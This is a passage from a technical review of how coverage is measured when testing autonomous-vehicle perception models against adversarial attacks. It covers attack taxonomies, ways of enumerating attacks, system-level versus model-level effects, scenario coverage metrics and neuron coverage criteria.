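Two other reviews used different rules to select overlapping sets of papers. Shen and colleagues searched leading conferences from 2017 to 2021 for attacks and defences that deal with the practical conditions of driving. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) included only attacks that made a whole vehicle misbehave. Its keyword search returned 9,748 papers, and 21 remained after filtering and reading.

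| Review | Papers | Best covered | Thin or empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 53 | Camera perception, 60% of targets | Prediction and planning, none |
| Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues | 21 | Perception, 13 papers | Planning, one paper; localisation and control, none |
| Khan and colleagues | 48 | Cameras and lidar, 17 papers each | Radar and fusion, seven papers each |

Only seven papers covered fusion, although manufacturers rely on it to catch the errors of individual sensors. The attacker interfered with one sensor in three of these papers and with several in the other four. Sixteen of the 48 papers suggested fusion as a defence, but according to Khan and colleagues, they gave no evidence that it would stop the attack in question. Only 15 papers included real-world tests.

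Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, by contrast, report that attacks are spread fairly evenly between cars with and without fusion. They looked at whether the attacked car combined several sensors, whereas Khan and colleagues counted attacks on the fusion itself, so the two findings are compatible. A coverage report that said only "fusion tested" could refer to either kind of attack.

The taxonomy of system-level attacks has 12 categories. Six describe the target and the attacker: the application domain, the model under attack, the system under attack, the object or data that the attacker alters, and the attacker's capabilities and knowledge. The other six cover the traffic scenario the attack needs, whether the attacker poisons training data or misleads a trained model, how specific the intended error is, how specific the intended vehicle failure is, the results at model level, and the results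 at system level. For example, a sticker on a stop sign might be classified as an attack on a car's sign detector that makes the detector miss the sign and the car fail to stop.

Sorting papers this way takes judgement. At least two assessors read each paper, and they had major disagreements over about 20 of the 228 entries in their shared spreadsheet and minor ones over about 80, which they settled in weekly meetings. The attacker's knowledge was among the most difficult categories, partly because many papers don't state their threat model. Measuring coverage also requires a list of possible targets. To find out which kinds of vehicle the literature had neglected, the team asked a language model, GPT-4-turbo, for a list of vehicle types, models and simulators, and checked its answers by hand. The literature covered none of the ships, underwater vehicles or spacecraft on that list. Eighteen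 of the 21 papers were about cars and three were about drones.

About a quarter of the works that Shen and colleagues reviewed included a system-level evaluation, and the other 74.6% tested only a component. Among works on camera object detection, only 7.4% included a system-level evaluation. By comparison, earlier reviews found such evaluations in all the attack papers on drones and 94% of those on speech recognition. Stop signs were the most studied target, but none of the attacks on them had gone through a system-level test. Two-thirds of the attacks assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the system, and only 9.3% assumed one with no access to its internals.

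### Enumerating attacks by their parts

A grid treats "optimised sticker" as one item, although an attacker can compute a sticker in many ways. Some researchers have therefore tried to enumerate the algorithms themselves. Assion, Schlicht and colleagues (2019), in *The Attack Generator*, objected that researchers were publishing attacks one by one, each with a fixed threat model, and that most defences faced only a handful of arbitrarily chosen attacks. They describe an attack as an optimisation problem combined with a method for solving it. The problem is to find the change δ that minimises

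Obj(F, D)(δ), subject to δ ∈ A,

where F is the model, D is the data that the attacker uses, and A is the set of changes available to him. For the stop sign, δ is the printed pattern and A contains the patterns that fit on the sign and leave it readable to drivers. Obj could be the detector's average confidence that it sees a stop sign, across a set of photographs. The attacker can then search by following gradients, or by trying random patterns and combining the best.

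Assion and colleagues list nine dimensions along which attacks differ, including how specific the intended error is, whether one pattern must work in many situations, and how the attacker keeps the change inconspicuous. Each dimension has between two and five options, and choosing one option from each gives 25,920 combinations. This figure is only a rough guide to size, because some options can apply together and some combinations are contradictory. For example, an attacker without access to the car's model can't use it to calculate the attack. Still, the number of combinations explains their advice to work on the parts of attacks instead of on finished attacks, since a new way of measuring how visible a change is would create a new version of every attack it fits.

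*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) enumerates attacks that make small changes to a model's input. It splits each attack into a surface and a traveler. The surface shows which changes to a given input look most promising. It is built from the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each pixel affects the model's score for each label. The traveler uses the surface to change the image step by step until the model errs.

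| Layer | Part | What it does | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Loss function | Turns the model's scores into one number that the attacker tries to change | 4 |
| Surface | Saliency map | Gives more weight to pixels that seem most useful | 3 |
| Surface | Norm | Makes a step change one pixel, all pixels equally, or each in proportion to its influence | 3 |
| Traveler | Random restart | Starts from a randomly altered image, or doesn't | 2 |
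| Traveler | Change of variables | Rewrites the problem so that pixel values stay in range, or doesn't | 2 |
| Traveler | Optimiser | Sets the size and direction of each step | 4 |

The options combine to give 576 attacks. Eight match well-known algorithms, and the other 568 were new. A tester who used all eight would have covered 1.4% of the attacks on this list.

The percentage of listed attacks tested depends on the list, just as grid coverage depends on the grid. Adding a fifth loss function would lengthen the list from 576 attacks to 720. The attacks are also not equally informative, since many behave almost alike, so Sheatsley and colleagues measured how well each one worked as well as counting them.

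### Ranking the attacks

Their ranking starts from a broader definition of the attacker's cost. Researchers usually measure only the size of the change to the input. Sheatsley and colleagues add computing time:

budget = size of the change + θ × computing time,

where θ expresses how much the attacker cares about speed. When θ is 0, time doesn't matter.

"The Space of Adversarial Strategies" ranks attacks by how close each comes to a hypothetical best attack, the Pareto Ensemble Attack. At each budget, this attack lowers the model's accuracy as far as the most effective real attack does. Suppose attack A leaves the model 40% accurate at a small budget and 30% accurate at a larger one, while attack B leaves it 60% and 5% accurate. The Pareto Ensemble Attack would leave it 40% and 5% accurate. Attack A is 25 points worse than that at the larger budget, and attack B is 20 points worse at the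 smaller one, so B ranks higher. The paper's actual ranking is based on the whole area between each attack's curve of accuracy against budget and the Pareto Ensemble Attack's curve.

None of the 576 attacks was best at every budget. The team also compared the smallest change each attack needed to push accuracy below 1% on a dataset of handwritten digits. Measured by straight-line distance, the change needed by the best new attack was half that of the best known one. It was 41% smaller by number of altered pixels and 8% smaller by the largest change to any pixel. Projected gradient descent, which many researchers regard as the state of the art, ranked only 49th of the 192 attacks built for that last measure.

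A tester who uses a few standard attacks can therefore overestimate how far an attacker has to alter an input, in one of these cases by a factor of two. The choice of attacks also has to fit the model under test. In one comparison on the digits, the ten best attacks against an ordinary model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 against a model trained on adversarial examples. A tester who reused the strongest attacks from an ordinary model on a hardened one could therefore overestimate the hardened model's robustness. Attack rankings on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images, didn't match those on any of the other datasets.

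The seven datasets in these experiments include digits, clothing, network traffic and malware, but no street scenes. The attacker always had full access to the model and could edit its input directly, without having to print a pattern for a stop sign or make it work from several distances. The imaginary best attack is only the best of the attacks on the list, and an attack built from different parts might beat it. The results mostly concern how much effort an attacker needs to find a weakness. They show that standard attacks can make this effort look greater than it is, but not how large the error would be for a real car.

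### When the model fails but the car still stops

An attack that defeats a model may not affect the car. Shen and colleagues tested this in a simulator with three published attacks that hide stop signs, using a driving system that included object detection, tracking, planning and control. The simulated car approached a junction in 45 scenarios, which combined five speeds from 10 to 30 miles per hour with three kinds of light and three kinds of weather.

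The attacks did about as well against the detector alone as their inventors had reported. ShapeShifter hid the sign in more than 90% of the images taken within 10 metres. But two of the three attacks did not cause the car to violate the stop line in any scenario, and ShapeShifter succeeded only at 10 miles per hour. This was mainly because the tracker kept the sign in memory, as many commercial cars do.

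Speed matters because a faster car takes fewer pictures as it approaches the sign. Suppose the camera takes 20 pictures per second and the tracker deletes a sign after 30 consecutive pictures without it. At 10 miles per hour, the car takes about 45 pictures over the last 10 metres, so an attack that hides the sign throughout could make the tracker delete it. At 30 miles per hour, ignoring braking, the car takes only about 15, so the tracker keeps the sign.

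This was a simulation, with tracker settings that an earlier paper had recommended, and a real car might behave differently. The team compared the simulated detection results for one of the attacks with results from 20 physical drives and found an average correlation of 0.75. That is reasonable support for the simulated detector, but it doesn't test the simulated braking. Wang and colleagues' tests of commercial cars are consistent with the simulation's results.

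Model-level results can overstate or understate the danger. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues summarise *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, which examined attacks that make objects disappear from a detector's output. The existing attacks had no effect at system level because their designers had ignored physical properties of the car, such as its braking limits and the position of its sensors. The researchers built these properties into a new design called SysAdv, which raised the success rate by about 70%, a figure that must mean percentage points if the old attacks never worked.

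Such details matter because a car needs distance to brake. At 25 miles per hour, a car that slows by 4 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop. A sticker that hides the sign only within the last 10 metres works too late, since the car is already braking. A sticker designed to work from 40 metres down to 16 targets the stretch where the car decides whether to stop, even if its average success over all distances is lower. A test team that had tried only the older, short-range design would have marked this class of attack as covered and harmless.

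Some attacks also cause harm without producing a wrong label. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe SlowTrack, which makes a detector report many false boxes so that the tracking software takes longer to run. The attack caused vehicles to crash in 95% of cases. A tester who counted only missed signs in single images would have had no reason to measure the delay. The tracker's memory could also help an attacker, because software that remembers a real sign may also remember a false one.

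### If every listed attack has been tried

Suppose a carmaker's team tries all 20 attack methods listed by Khan and colleagues in a real car, and none makes the car miss a stop. The team can report 100% coverage of the list, but the car may still have many weaknesses, depending on how well the team carried out the attacks, which attacks the list leaves out, and how many versions of each attack the team tried.

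Published attacks are often hard to carry out. Shen and colleagues found that only seven of 34 papers from security conferences had released their code, and only one of 12 works on sensor attacks had. Testers would have to rebuild most of the attacks from written descriptions, and if a badly rebuilt laser fails to confuse the camera, the result looks the same as it would for a secure car. Recording how well each attack works against the model it first defeated would help distinguish a faulty rebuild from a secure car, but a plain coverage figure doesn't require that.

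The list reflects what researchers found interesting, affordable and publishable. Khan and colleagues say that its completeness "is necessarily bounded" by their 48 papers, and they expect new methods. The list has already grown since the 2022 review, in which Shen and colleagues found no attacks on availability, meaning attacks that delay or stop a component's output. Khan and colleagues' review has a class for denial of service, with three papers. A team that had tested every attack in the 2022 review would have had no test for attacks that slow the software.

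Even if a team tested every attack method, it could not test the countless variants of each one. One attack pattern may fail and the next succeed, as the SysAdv redesign showed. For narrow sets of changes, mathematical proof can sometimes cover all the variants at once. Otherwise, the team has tested only a few of a practically unlimited number of variants, and it chose them because they worked on other systems.

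The team would still have learned something about the effort an attack takes. An attacker who copies published stickers and lamps, with about the same skill as the testers, will probably fail against this car and will need to develop his own attack. That can be an obstacle, but the team can't tell from the result how large it is or how many weaknesses are left in the car. The team also can't estimate the probability of failure in ordinary driving, because nobody picked the attacks at random from a defined population.

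A more direct check on the inference would be to freeze the list on some date, harden a car until every listed attack fails, and then count how many of the attacks published over the next few years succeed against it. If hardly any succeeded, "every listed attack tried" would be some evidence about attacks not yet listed. None of the three reviews ran this experiment.

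## What does scenario coverage count, and does it count an attacker?

A list of published attacks leaves out most of the circumstances in which an attack happens. In the simulation by Shen and colleagues, the ShapeShifter attack made a car violate the stop line at 10 miles per hour and at no higher speed, so a team that tested only at 30 miles per hour would have thought the attack harmless. Engineers who assess automated driving instead describe the situations a car may meet, test it in a selection of them and report how much of the whole they have covered, partly because regulators want tests to cover the conditions in which the car will operate.

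### Scenarios, categories and tags

*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviews 86 papers and collects the usual definitions. A scene is a snapshot of the road, the objects on it and everyone involved. A scenario is a series of scenes over time, such as a car approaching a junction while a cyclist crosses. The operational design domain (ODD) is the conditions an automated driving function is designed for, such as motorways in dry weather.

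Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "the car approaches a stop sign in the rain". A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters that have ranges, such as a speed of 10 to 30 miles per hour and a sign that comes into view 20 to 60 metres away. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a single value.

The number of concrete scenarios is practically infinite, so the share a team has tested is not a useful measure. Testers therefore group scenarios. A scenario category, such as "another vehicle cuts in", contains every concrete scenario that fits the description. A tag records a further property, such as rain or a lorry in the left lane.

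### Boxes to tick

Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, proposed measuring the share of possible situations in which testers have tried a robot. They wanted a list of situations that didn't come from the robot's own software. If a program distinguishes dry, wet and icy roads, testers can test all three cases and never notice that it doesn't handle snow.

They required that testers be able to calculate any such measure as a percentage and reach 100% in practice. Testers can't calculate the share of all faults found, because nobody knows the total number of faults. They can't reach 100% of all possible road maps, because even a small simulated world allows an enormous number of maps.

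Their example satisfies both. Suppose roads can meet a junction only from the north, east, south or west, and at least one road must be there, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 junction shapes. Suppose also that the car can meet four kinds of road user: a car, a bicycle, a lorry and a pedestrian. Testers who must try every shape and every road user at least once have 19 items to cover, while those who must try every road user at every shape have 60 combinations.

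Suppose the car's software ignores the length of other vehicles, and at one junction it turns too early, into the path of a lorry whose rear end is still swinging round. Only the 60-box list requires a test with a lorry at that shape of junction. But the collision happens only if the two vehicles also arrive from particular directions at particular times, which neither list records. Alexander and colleagues concede that testers could tick all 60 boxes without running a test that shows the fault.

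Testers also have to decide when to count a combination as covered. They can count it before the test if the map contains both the lorry and the junction, or only after the car has met the lorry there. The stricter rule gives better evidence but makes tests harder to arrange, because testers have to predict what the car will do.

Merging many situations into one box assumes that the car would fail in all of them or in none. Alexander and colleagues call this a uniformity hypothesis and argue that a coverage measure is worth little without a theory that supports this assumption, perhaps based on what has caused trouble for similar robots. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) later applied the idea to testing a drone in a mine.

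### Four metrics for recorded driving

Other researchers start from recordings of real traffic. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, defines four metrics. One measures how well the collected scenarios cover the ODD, and the other three measure how much of the recorded driving the scenarios account for.

Tag coverage requires every tag to appear with every scenario category at least n times. If N(L, C) is the number of recorded scenarios of category C that carry tag L, then

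tag coverage = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories),

where the sum runs over all pairs of tag and category. Suppose that a team wants ten recordings of each pair. For approaches to a stop sign it has 25 in rain, ten at night and four in low sun. For approaches to a traffic light it has 12, none and seven. The formula gives no credit beyond ten, so the team scores 10 + 10 + 4 + 10 + 0 + 7 = 41 out of 60, or 68%. If one recording of each pair were enough, it would score five out of six, or 83%.

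Time coverage is the share of recorded moments during which at least one listed scenario is under way. With M(t) for the number of scenarios at moment t,

time coverage = Σ min(n, M(t)) / (n × number of moments),

and a value of n above one gives extra credit when several scenarios overlap.

Actor coverage starts from a set A of relevant road users, for example all those that came within 50 metres of the car, and a set B of road users with a part in at least one scenario:

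actor coverage = |A ∩ B| / |A|.

Actor-over-time coverage also accounts for how long each road user was relevant. The analyst calculates the share of that time each road user spent in a scenario, then averages the shares. Suppose a lorry is near the car for 20 seconds but is part of a scenario for only 5, while a motorcycle is nearby for 10 seconds and is part of a scenario throughout. Actor coverage is 100%, but actor-over-time coverage is the average of 25% and 100%, or 62.5%.

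De Gelder and colleagues tried the metrics on highD, a dataset of vehicle movements extracted from drone videos of German motorways. It contains more than 40,000 kilometres of driving at six locations. The team treated each of nearly 110,000 vehicles as the car under study and extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as cutting in, overtaking and following a braking vehicle. They used 18 tags to describe the type, position, relative speed and manoeuvres of nearby vehicles.

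The rarest pair of tag and category had 12 recordings, so tag coverage was 100% for any n up to 12. Actor coverage reached 100% only for vehicles in the car's own lane that came within ten metres in front of it. It fell when the team included neighbouring lanes, because few of the ten categories give vehicles there a main role.

Time coverage was about 75%. The rest of the time, either no other vehicle was nearby or none fitted any of the ten descriptions. De Gelder and colleagues point out that adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", where the ego vehicle is the car under study, would raise time coverage to 100%.

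A category for driving with a clear road ahead may be sensible to add, since such driving is normal and deserves tests. But adding it would raise the score without any new recording or testing, because it covers moments that the other categories leave out. De Gelder and colleagues give a more extreme case, a catalogue with only the categories "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", which would score 100% on any recording. Time coverage measures how well the catalogue fits the data, and sufficiently vague categories fit any data. A low score is more useful than a high one because the analyst can then examine the moments that no category covers. But the score also depends on the detection software, which can lower it by missing scenarios or raise it by detecting scenarios that aren't there.

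The highD data consists of positions and movements, so a lorry with an adversarial pattern on its rear doors would get the same tags as a plain lorry.

### Combinations of parameters

Tags and categories leave out most combinations of conditions. Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) count these combinations directly in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*. If n features of a scenario can each be present or absent independently, there are 2ⁿ classes, one for each combination. With three features there are eight classes, so a set of test drives that contains only one class covers 12.5% of them.

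Some parameters, such as distance, have a continuous range. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) treats the parameters as the dimensions of a space. The volume of this space is the product of the widths of the continuous ranges and the numbers of options for the discrete parameters. Coverage is the share of this volume in which engineers have verified that the car is safe.

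This share depends on how the engineers describe each parameter. Suppose a team has verified a car's response to a stop sign at distances from 5 to 25 metres, out of a range from 5 to 45. Coverage is 50% when measured by distance. The team could equally use the sign's size in the camera image, which is inversely proportional to distance. The same tests would then cover 90% of the range.

Testing every combination of values is rarely possible. Ten parameters for the approach to the stop sign, such as speed, angle, height of the sun, rain and wear on the sign, with five values each, give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. Combinatorial testing, or t-way testing, instead requires that for every set of t parameters, each combination of their values appears in at least one test.

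With t = 2, also called pairwise testing, there are 45 ways to choose two parameters and 25 combinations of values for each pair, or 1,125 items. Each test sets all ten parameters, so it covers 45 items. At least 25 tests are needed, because each pair of parameters has 25 combinations. Ten parameters need a few more, since no set of 25 tests covers all 1,125 items.

| Parameters combined | Ways to choose them | Combinations to exercise | Tests needed, at least |
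|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 1,125 | 25 |
| 3 | 120 | 15,000 | 125 |
| 4 | 210 | 131,250 | 625 |
| 10 | 1 | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

Pairwise testing works well if each failure depends on only one or two parameters. But suppose the car misses the sign only when the sun is low, the road is wet, the sign is faded and it approaches at a sharp angle. Those four parameters have 625 combinations of values, so 25 tests can cover at most 4% of them, and 40 tests at most 6.4%. The team could truthfully report 100% pairwise coverage and most likely never have run the test that fails.

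Full four-way coverage would include it if the dangerous sun height is one of the five listed values, but would take at least 625 tests. The number of tests required is a problem for scenario testing in general. Amersbach and Winner (2019), in *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, estimated how many scenarios would be equivalent to the distance a car would have to drive to demonstrate its safety, and how many a manufacturer could feasibly simulate. The two numbers differed by about a factor of ten.

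### Scenario types that nobody has recorded

All these percentages depend on having a good list of categories or parameters. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) tried to estimate from driving data whether a list of scenario types is complete. They used the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets a collector must buy to get every picture in a series.

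The analyst sorts the recorded scenarios into types and counts how often each occurs. She then adds an imaginary, unrecorded type and assigns it a small probability. A computer draws scenarios at random until every type has turned up, including the imaginary one, and repeats this many times. The analyst then finds how many scenarios are enough to include every type in, for example, 99% of the runs. If she has already recorded more than that and has met no new type, she concludes that the list isn't missing any type at least as probable as the imaginary one.

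In one example with 45 known types and an imaginary type that makes up one scenario in 10,000, the required number of scenarios was 46,561, so a collection of 50,000 would pass. For an imaginary type ten times rarer, the required number was 512,982, and the same collection would fail. Hauer and colleagues made up the frequencies of the 45 types, but the exact frequencies matter little because the rarest type nearly always takes longest to find. Considering only the rarest type gives almost the same figure in the first case, since 46,050 independent draws have about a 1% chance of missing a type with a probability of one in 10,000.

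The method limits how common any one unseen type can be, but not how many such types there are. If 10,000 types were missing from the list and each made up one scenario in a billion, together they would account for one scenario in 100,000. A collection of 50,000 scenarios would miss all of them about 61% of the time.

Hauer and colleagues also note that the calculation assumes the recorded scenarios are independent, and that the analyst has little guidance in choosing the probability of the imaginary type. They add that the data has to come from the places where the car will drive, since more recordings from flat country are unlikely to contain scenarios typical of mountains.

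A complete list of scenario types also doesn't make a good set of tests. In another example from the same study, a car changes lanes into a gap that is too small. After an update it keeps a larger distance and stays in its lane, so the same traffic no longer tests a lane change. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt later argued that using recorded drives as tests is generally equivalent to testing at random, and that engineers have to derive new tests for each new system.

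*Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts* (Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein, 2024) distinguishes coverage from completeness. Coverage is the measurable extent to which a set of scenarios or parameters represents an ODD or another predefined set. Completeness is whether the scheme itself can describe everything that matters. If a scheme has no parameter for the state of a sign's surface, a team can reach 100% coverage without recording whether any sign had a sticker on it. *scenario.center* (2024) describes a scenario database whose developers say they can argue for completeness in a single use case, but not for the whole database without knowing its application, because applications differ in the traffic and level of detail they require.

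### Does more scenario coverage find more faults?

The few experiments on this question are small and not encouraging. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, built a simple simulated car that had to find a target on a road network without hitting anything or leaving its lane. They described each situation by three distances, such as the distance from start to target, and divided each into six levels, which gives 216 cells. One test generator produced random maps and ran only those that filled an empty cell. The other ran every random map it produced. Both had the same amount of computing time.

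The generator that aimed for coverage reached about 80% of the cells, against 36% for the random one. Both found all seven faults the researchers had planted in the car's software. The coverage generator found an average of 5.05 faults per map, and the random one found 4.50. In further tests with coverage between 38% and 68%, differences in coverage accounted for only about 17% of the variation in how often runs revealed a fault.

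These faults were easy to find, which left little room for either method to do better. Even without a planted fault, the simulated car also had accidents in about a third of its runs. Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, therefore planted subtler faults in a car that used a camera to brake for other vehicles at a junction in the CARLA driving simulator. One fault raised the detector's confidence threshold for reporting a vehicle from 0.70 to 0.80.

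Hawkins and Alexander expected the coverage method to do better, but random testing revealed more failures overall. With one of the faults, the coverage method produced fewer failures than with no fault, which suggests that chance played a large part in the counts. They still expect coverage to help more with mature software in a more complicated world, but neither experiment tested that. So far, there is little evidence that a higher coverage percentage means fewer remaining faults.

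### Where the attacker is missing

More recent work has made it easier to count scenarios in large collections of real driving. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) searched 90,000 short scenes from the fleet of the self-driving company Nuro for 68 types of conflict, such as rear-end and turning, taken from an American study of human drivers. A mostly automated tool labelled 10,000 scenes. The team used some of these to train a model that interprets images and text, which then labelled the other 80,000. They trained SCOUT, a much smaller network, to reproduce those labels from data that the car's perception system had already computed.

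On 2,000 test scenes, the larger model scored 0.84 and SCOUT 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. SCOUT took about seven seconds per scene, compared with 69 for the larger model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person. SCOUT's scores measure agreement with the mostly automated tool, so they would not reveal the tool's own errors.

None of the 68 types is an attack, and the method could easily miss one. Nuro's scenes came from moments when readings such as deceleration or distance to a collision were interesting. A car that doesn't detect a stop sign won't brake for it, and if the junction is empty, those readings may look normal. SCOUT also relies on the car's own perception data, so an attack that hides a vehicle from the car might also hide it from the coverage count.

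Scenario coverage often omits attackers. The 18 tags in the highD experiment describe ordinary traffic, and Zhang, Tao and colleagues excluded papers that mainly concern cybersecurity or misuse. But they explain that dangerous scenarios stay unknown because nobody has thought of a relevant factor or nobody has tried a particular combination of known factors, and this fits attacks well. A sticker on a sign is a factor nobody has thought of until someone adds it to the list. After that, testers have to find the dangerous combinations that include it, and the methods above can help.

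### Adding the attack as a parameter

For the attacker with the stop sign, a tester could add his choices to the ordinary driving conditions:

| Parameter | Five values | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker pattern | Five patterns that defeat public models | The attacker |
| Sticker position | Top, bottom, left, right, centre | The attacker |
| Distance at which the sign comes into view | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 metres | The attacker, by choosing the junction |
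| Light | Overcast, high sun, low sun, dusk, night | Nobody, but the attacker can wait |
| Speed | 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 miles per hour | The car, within what the road allows |

These five parameters have 3,125 combinations, but 25 well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values. The simulation by Shen and colleagues comes close to this design. It varied speed, light and weather as well as the attack, but did not treat the sticker's pattern and position as separate parameters. The taxonomy by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues also records the traffic scenario each attack needs, but uses it to sort papers rather than to define a grid of tests.

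The uniformity hypothesis is weakest for the pattern parameter. A car that stops correctly when the sign comes into view at 40 metres and at 50 will probably also stop at 45, but results for five patterns are weak evidence about a sixth that an attacker has optimised.

A better design would leave the pattern out of the grid and search for it. For each of the 625 combinations of the other four parameters, the testers could let an attack algorithm try 10,000 patterns and record the most damaging one. If each simulated approach takes ten seconds, the whole search takes about two years on one computer, or a week on 100. A combination would count as covered only after a search of a stated length. Unlike ordinary scenario coverage, the result would provide evidence about how much effort an attacker needs.

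### Why traffic frequencies don't limit an attacker

Scenario databases also record how often each scenario occurs, and a team could use these frequencies to decide what to test. Alexander and colleagues mention a rule of trying every situation with an estimated probability of at least one in a million. They warn that the estimates will contain errors, so a team with that target might have to include everything down to one in 100 million.

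This approach is reasonable for accidents. If p(s) is the probability of scenario s in ordinary driving, and f(s) is the chance that the car fails in it, the overall failure rate is the sum of p(s) × f(s) over all scenarios. Rare scenarios contribute little, even if the car always fails in them.

An attacker changes p(s), the probability of each scenario. Suppose a sticker makes the car miss the stop sign on 90% of approaches when the sun is low, the road is dry and the car is slow, and never otherwise. If those conditions hold on one approach in 1,000, a sticker left on the sign all year would cause a miss on 0.09% of approaches. An attacker who puts it on a sign on a slow road, on a clear evening, has a 90% chance with each car that passes. The attacker's chance of success is the largest f(s), the failure rate in scenario s, among the scenarios they can arrange or wait for. The average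 over ordinary traffic can be a thousand times smaller.

Recorded traffic may also contain no stickers. The coupon collector's method would then correctly show that sticker attacks occur in fewer than one in 10,000 scenarios. That figure reflects what attackers have done so far, and it could change within days if somebody published a working pattern.

Frequencies help estimate how long an attacker must wait for the right conditions. If the sun is low and the road dry on one evening in ten, he waits ten days on average. That is hardly an obstacle if any car will do as a victim, but it is a greater one if he wants to stop a particular car from detecting the sign on a particular evening.

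## What do neural coverage criteria measure?

Scenario coverage includes an attack, such as stickers, only after somebody adds it to the list. Neural coverage criteria don't need such a list because they measure how much of the network's internal behavior the tests exercise. Ink, projected light and lamps can change the network's output only by changing the intermediate values it computes. If testers could exercise every internal state of the network, they wouldn't have to think of each attack in advance. It is difficult to decide what counts as an internal state, and researchers have proposed more than a dozen definitions since 2017.

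### From statements to neurons

A neuron is a small calculation inside a neural network. It multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero (ReLU). Neurons form layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) compares neurons to the statements of an ordinary program, since both transform the results of earlier ones. Programmers check which statements their tests have run because a fault in a statement that never runs stays hidden. The same check reveals little about a neural network, because its rules are in the learned weights, not the code. For most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

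They therefore proposed neuron coverage. For a set of tests T, a set of neurons N and a threshold t,

neuron coverage = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|,

where out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x. The formula printed in the paper requires every test to activate the neuron, but the definition in words doesn't, and later work such as *RobOT* (2021) asks for at least one test.

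Suppose a very simple sign classifier has three neurons, whose outputs ranged from 0 to 1 on the training images. The final layer computes n₁ − 3n₂ − 2n₃, where nᵢ is the output of neuron i, and reports a stop sign if the result is positive.

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Stop sign |
| Speed limit sign | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 | −2.90 | Other sign |
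| Stop sign with the attacker's sticker | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.12 | −0.02 | Other sign |

The testers have run only the first two images. At a threshold of 0.5, these activate neurons 1 and 2, so neuron coverage is 67%. Coverage for the same images is 100% at a threshold of 0.25 and 33% at 0.85.

The analogy with program statements is loose, because a statement that doesn't run has no effect on the result, while a neuron below the threshold can still affect the network's answer (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*). For the clean stop sign, neuron 2 counts as inactive at 0.2, yet it lowers the score by 0.6, and the final score is only 0.1.

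Neuron coverage also ignores which neurons activate together. Pei and colleagues illustrate the danger of untested states with a network that sorts images into faces and cars. One neuron responds to noses and another to red, and the network might mistake a clown with a red nose for a car. Random images would rarely activate both neurons together, but a photograph of an ordinary face and one of a red car would activate them separately, which is enough to cover both. A test set could therefore reach full neuron coverage without including any image that activates both at once.

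DeepXplore, the tool that Pei and colleagues built, looks for such errors by combining coverage with disagreement between networks. It takes several networks trained for the same task and an image on which they agree, then follows the gradient to change the image, aiming to make one network disagree with the others and to activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated. Rules keep the images realistic, for example by allowing only a uniform change in brightness. In one case, a steering network turned left correctly on a picture of a bend but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

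### Dividing a neuron's range

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) replaced the single threshold with ranges, set by the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data. Values between these limits form the neuron's major function region, and values outside them are corner cases. Ma and colleagues expected to find faults in both.

To measure how well tests cover the major function region, they divide it into k equal sections for each neuron:

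k-multisection coverage = number of sections reached, over all neurons / (k × |N|).

With four sections per neuron, the example has 12 sections to cover. The first two images reach the top and bottom sections of neurons 1 and 2, and the two lowest sections of neuron 3, so coverage is 6/12, or 50%. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines the criterion more strictly and counts a neuron as covered only when the tests have reached all its sections. The same images cover none of the three neurons under that rule.

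Three related criteria use the same recorded outputs:

- Boundary coverage gives each neuron two corner-case regions, one below its training range and one above, and measures the share of these regions that tests reach.
- Strong activation coverage is the share of neurons that tests push above their training range.
- Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the k highest outputs in their layer for at least one test.

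In the example, boundary coverage and strong activation coverage are 0 because no output falls outside the range from 0 to 1. Top-1 coverage is 2/3 because neurons 1 and 2 each have the highest output once.

The testers then add the image with the sticker. The network no longer reports a stop sign, but none of these figures changes. Neuron 1 is still the only active neuron and still has the highest output, every output falls into the same section as for the clean sign, and none leaves the training range. Each neuron's output changes by only 0.02, but the final layer adds the three changes together, which pushes the score below zero.

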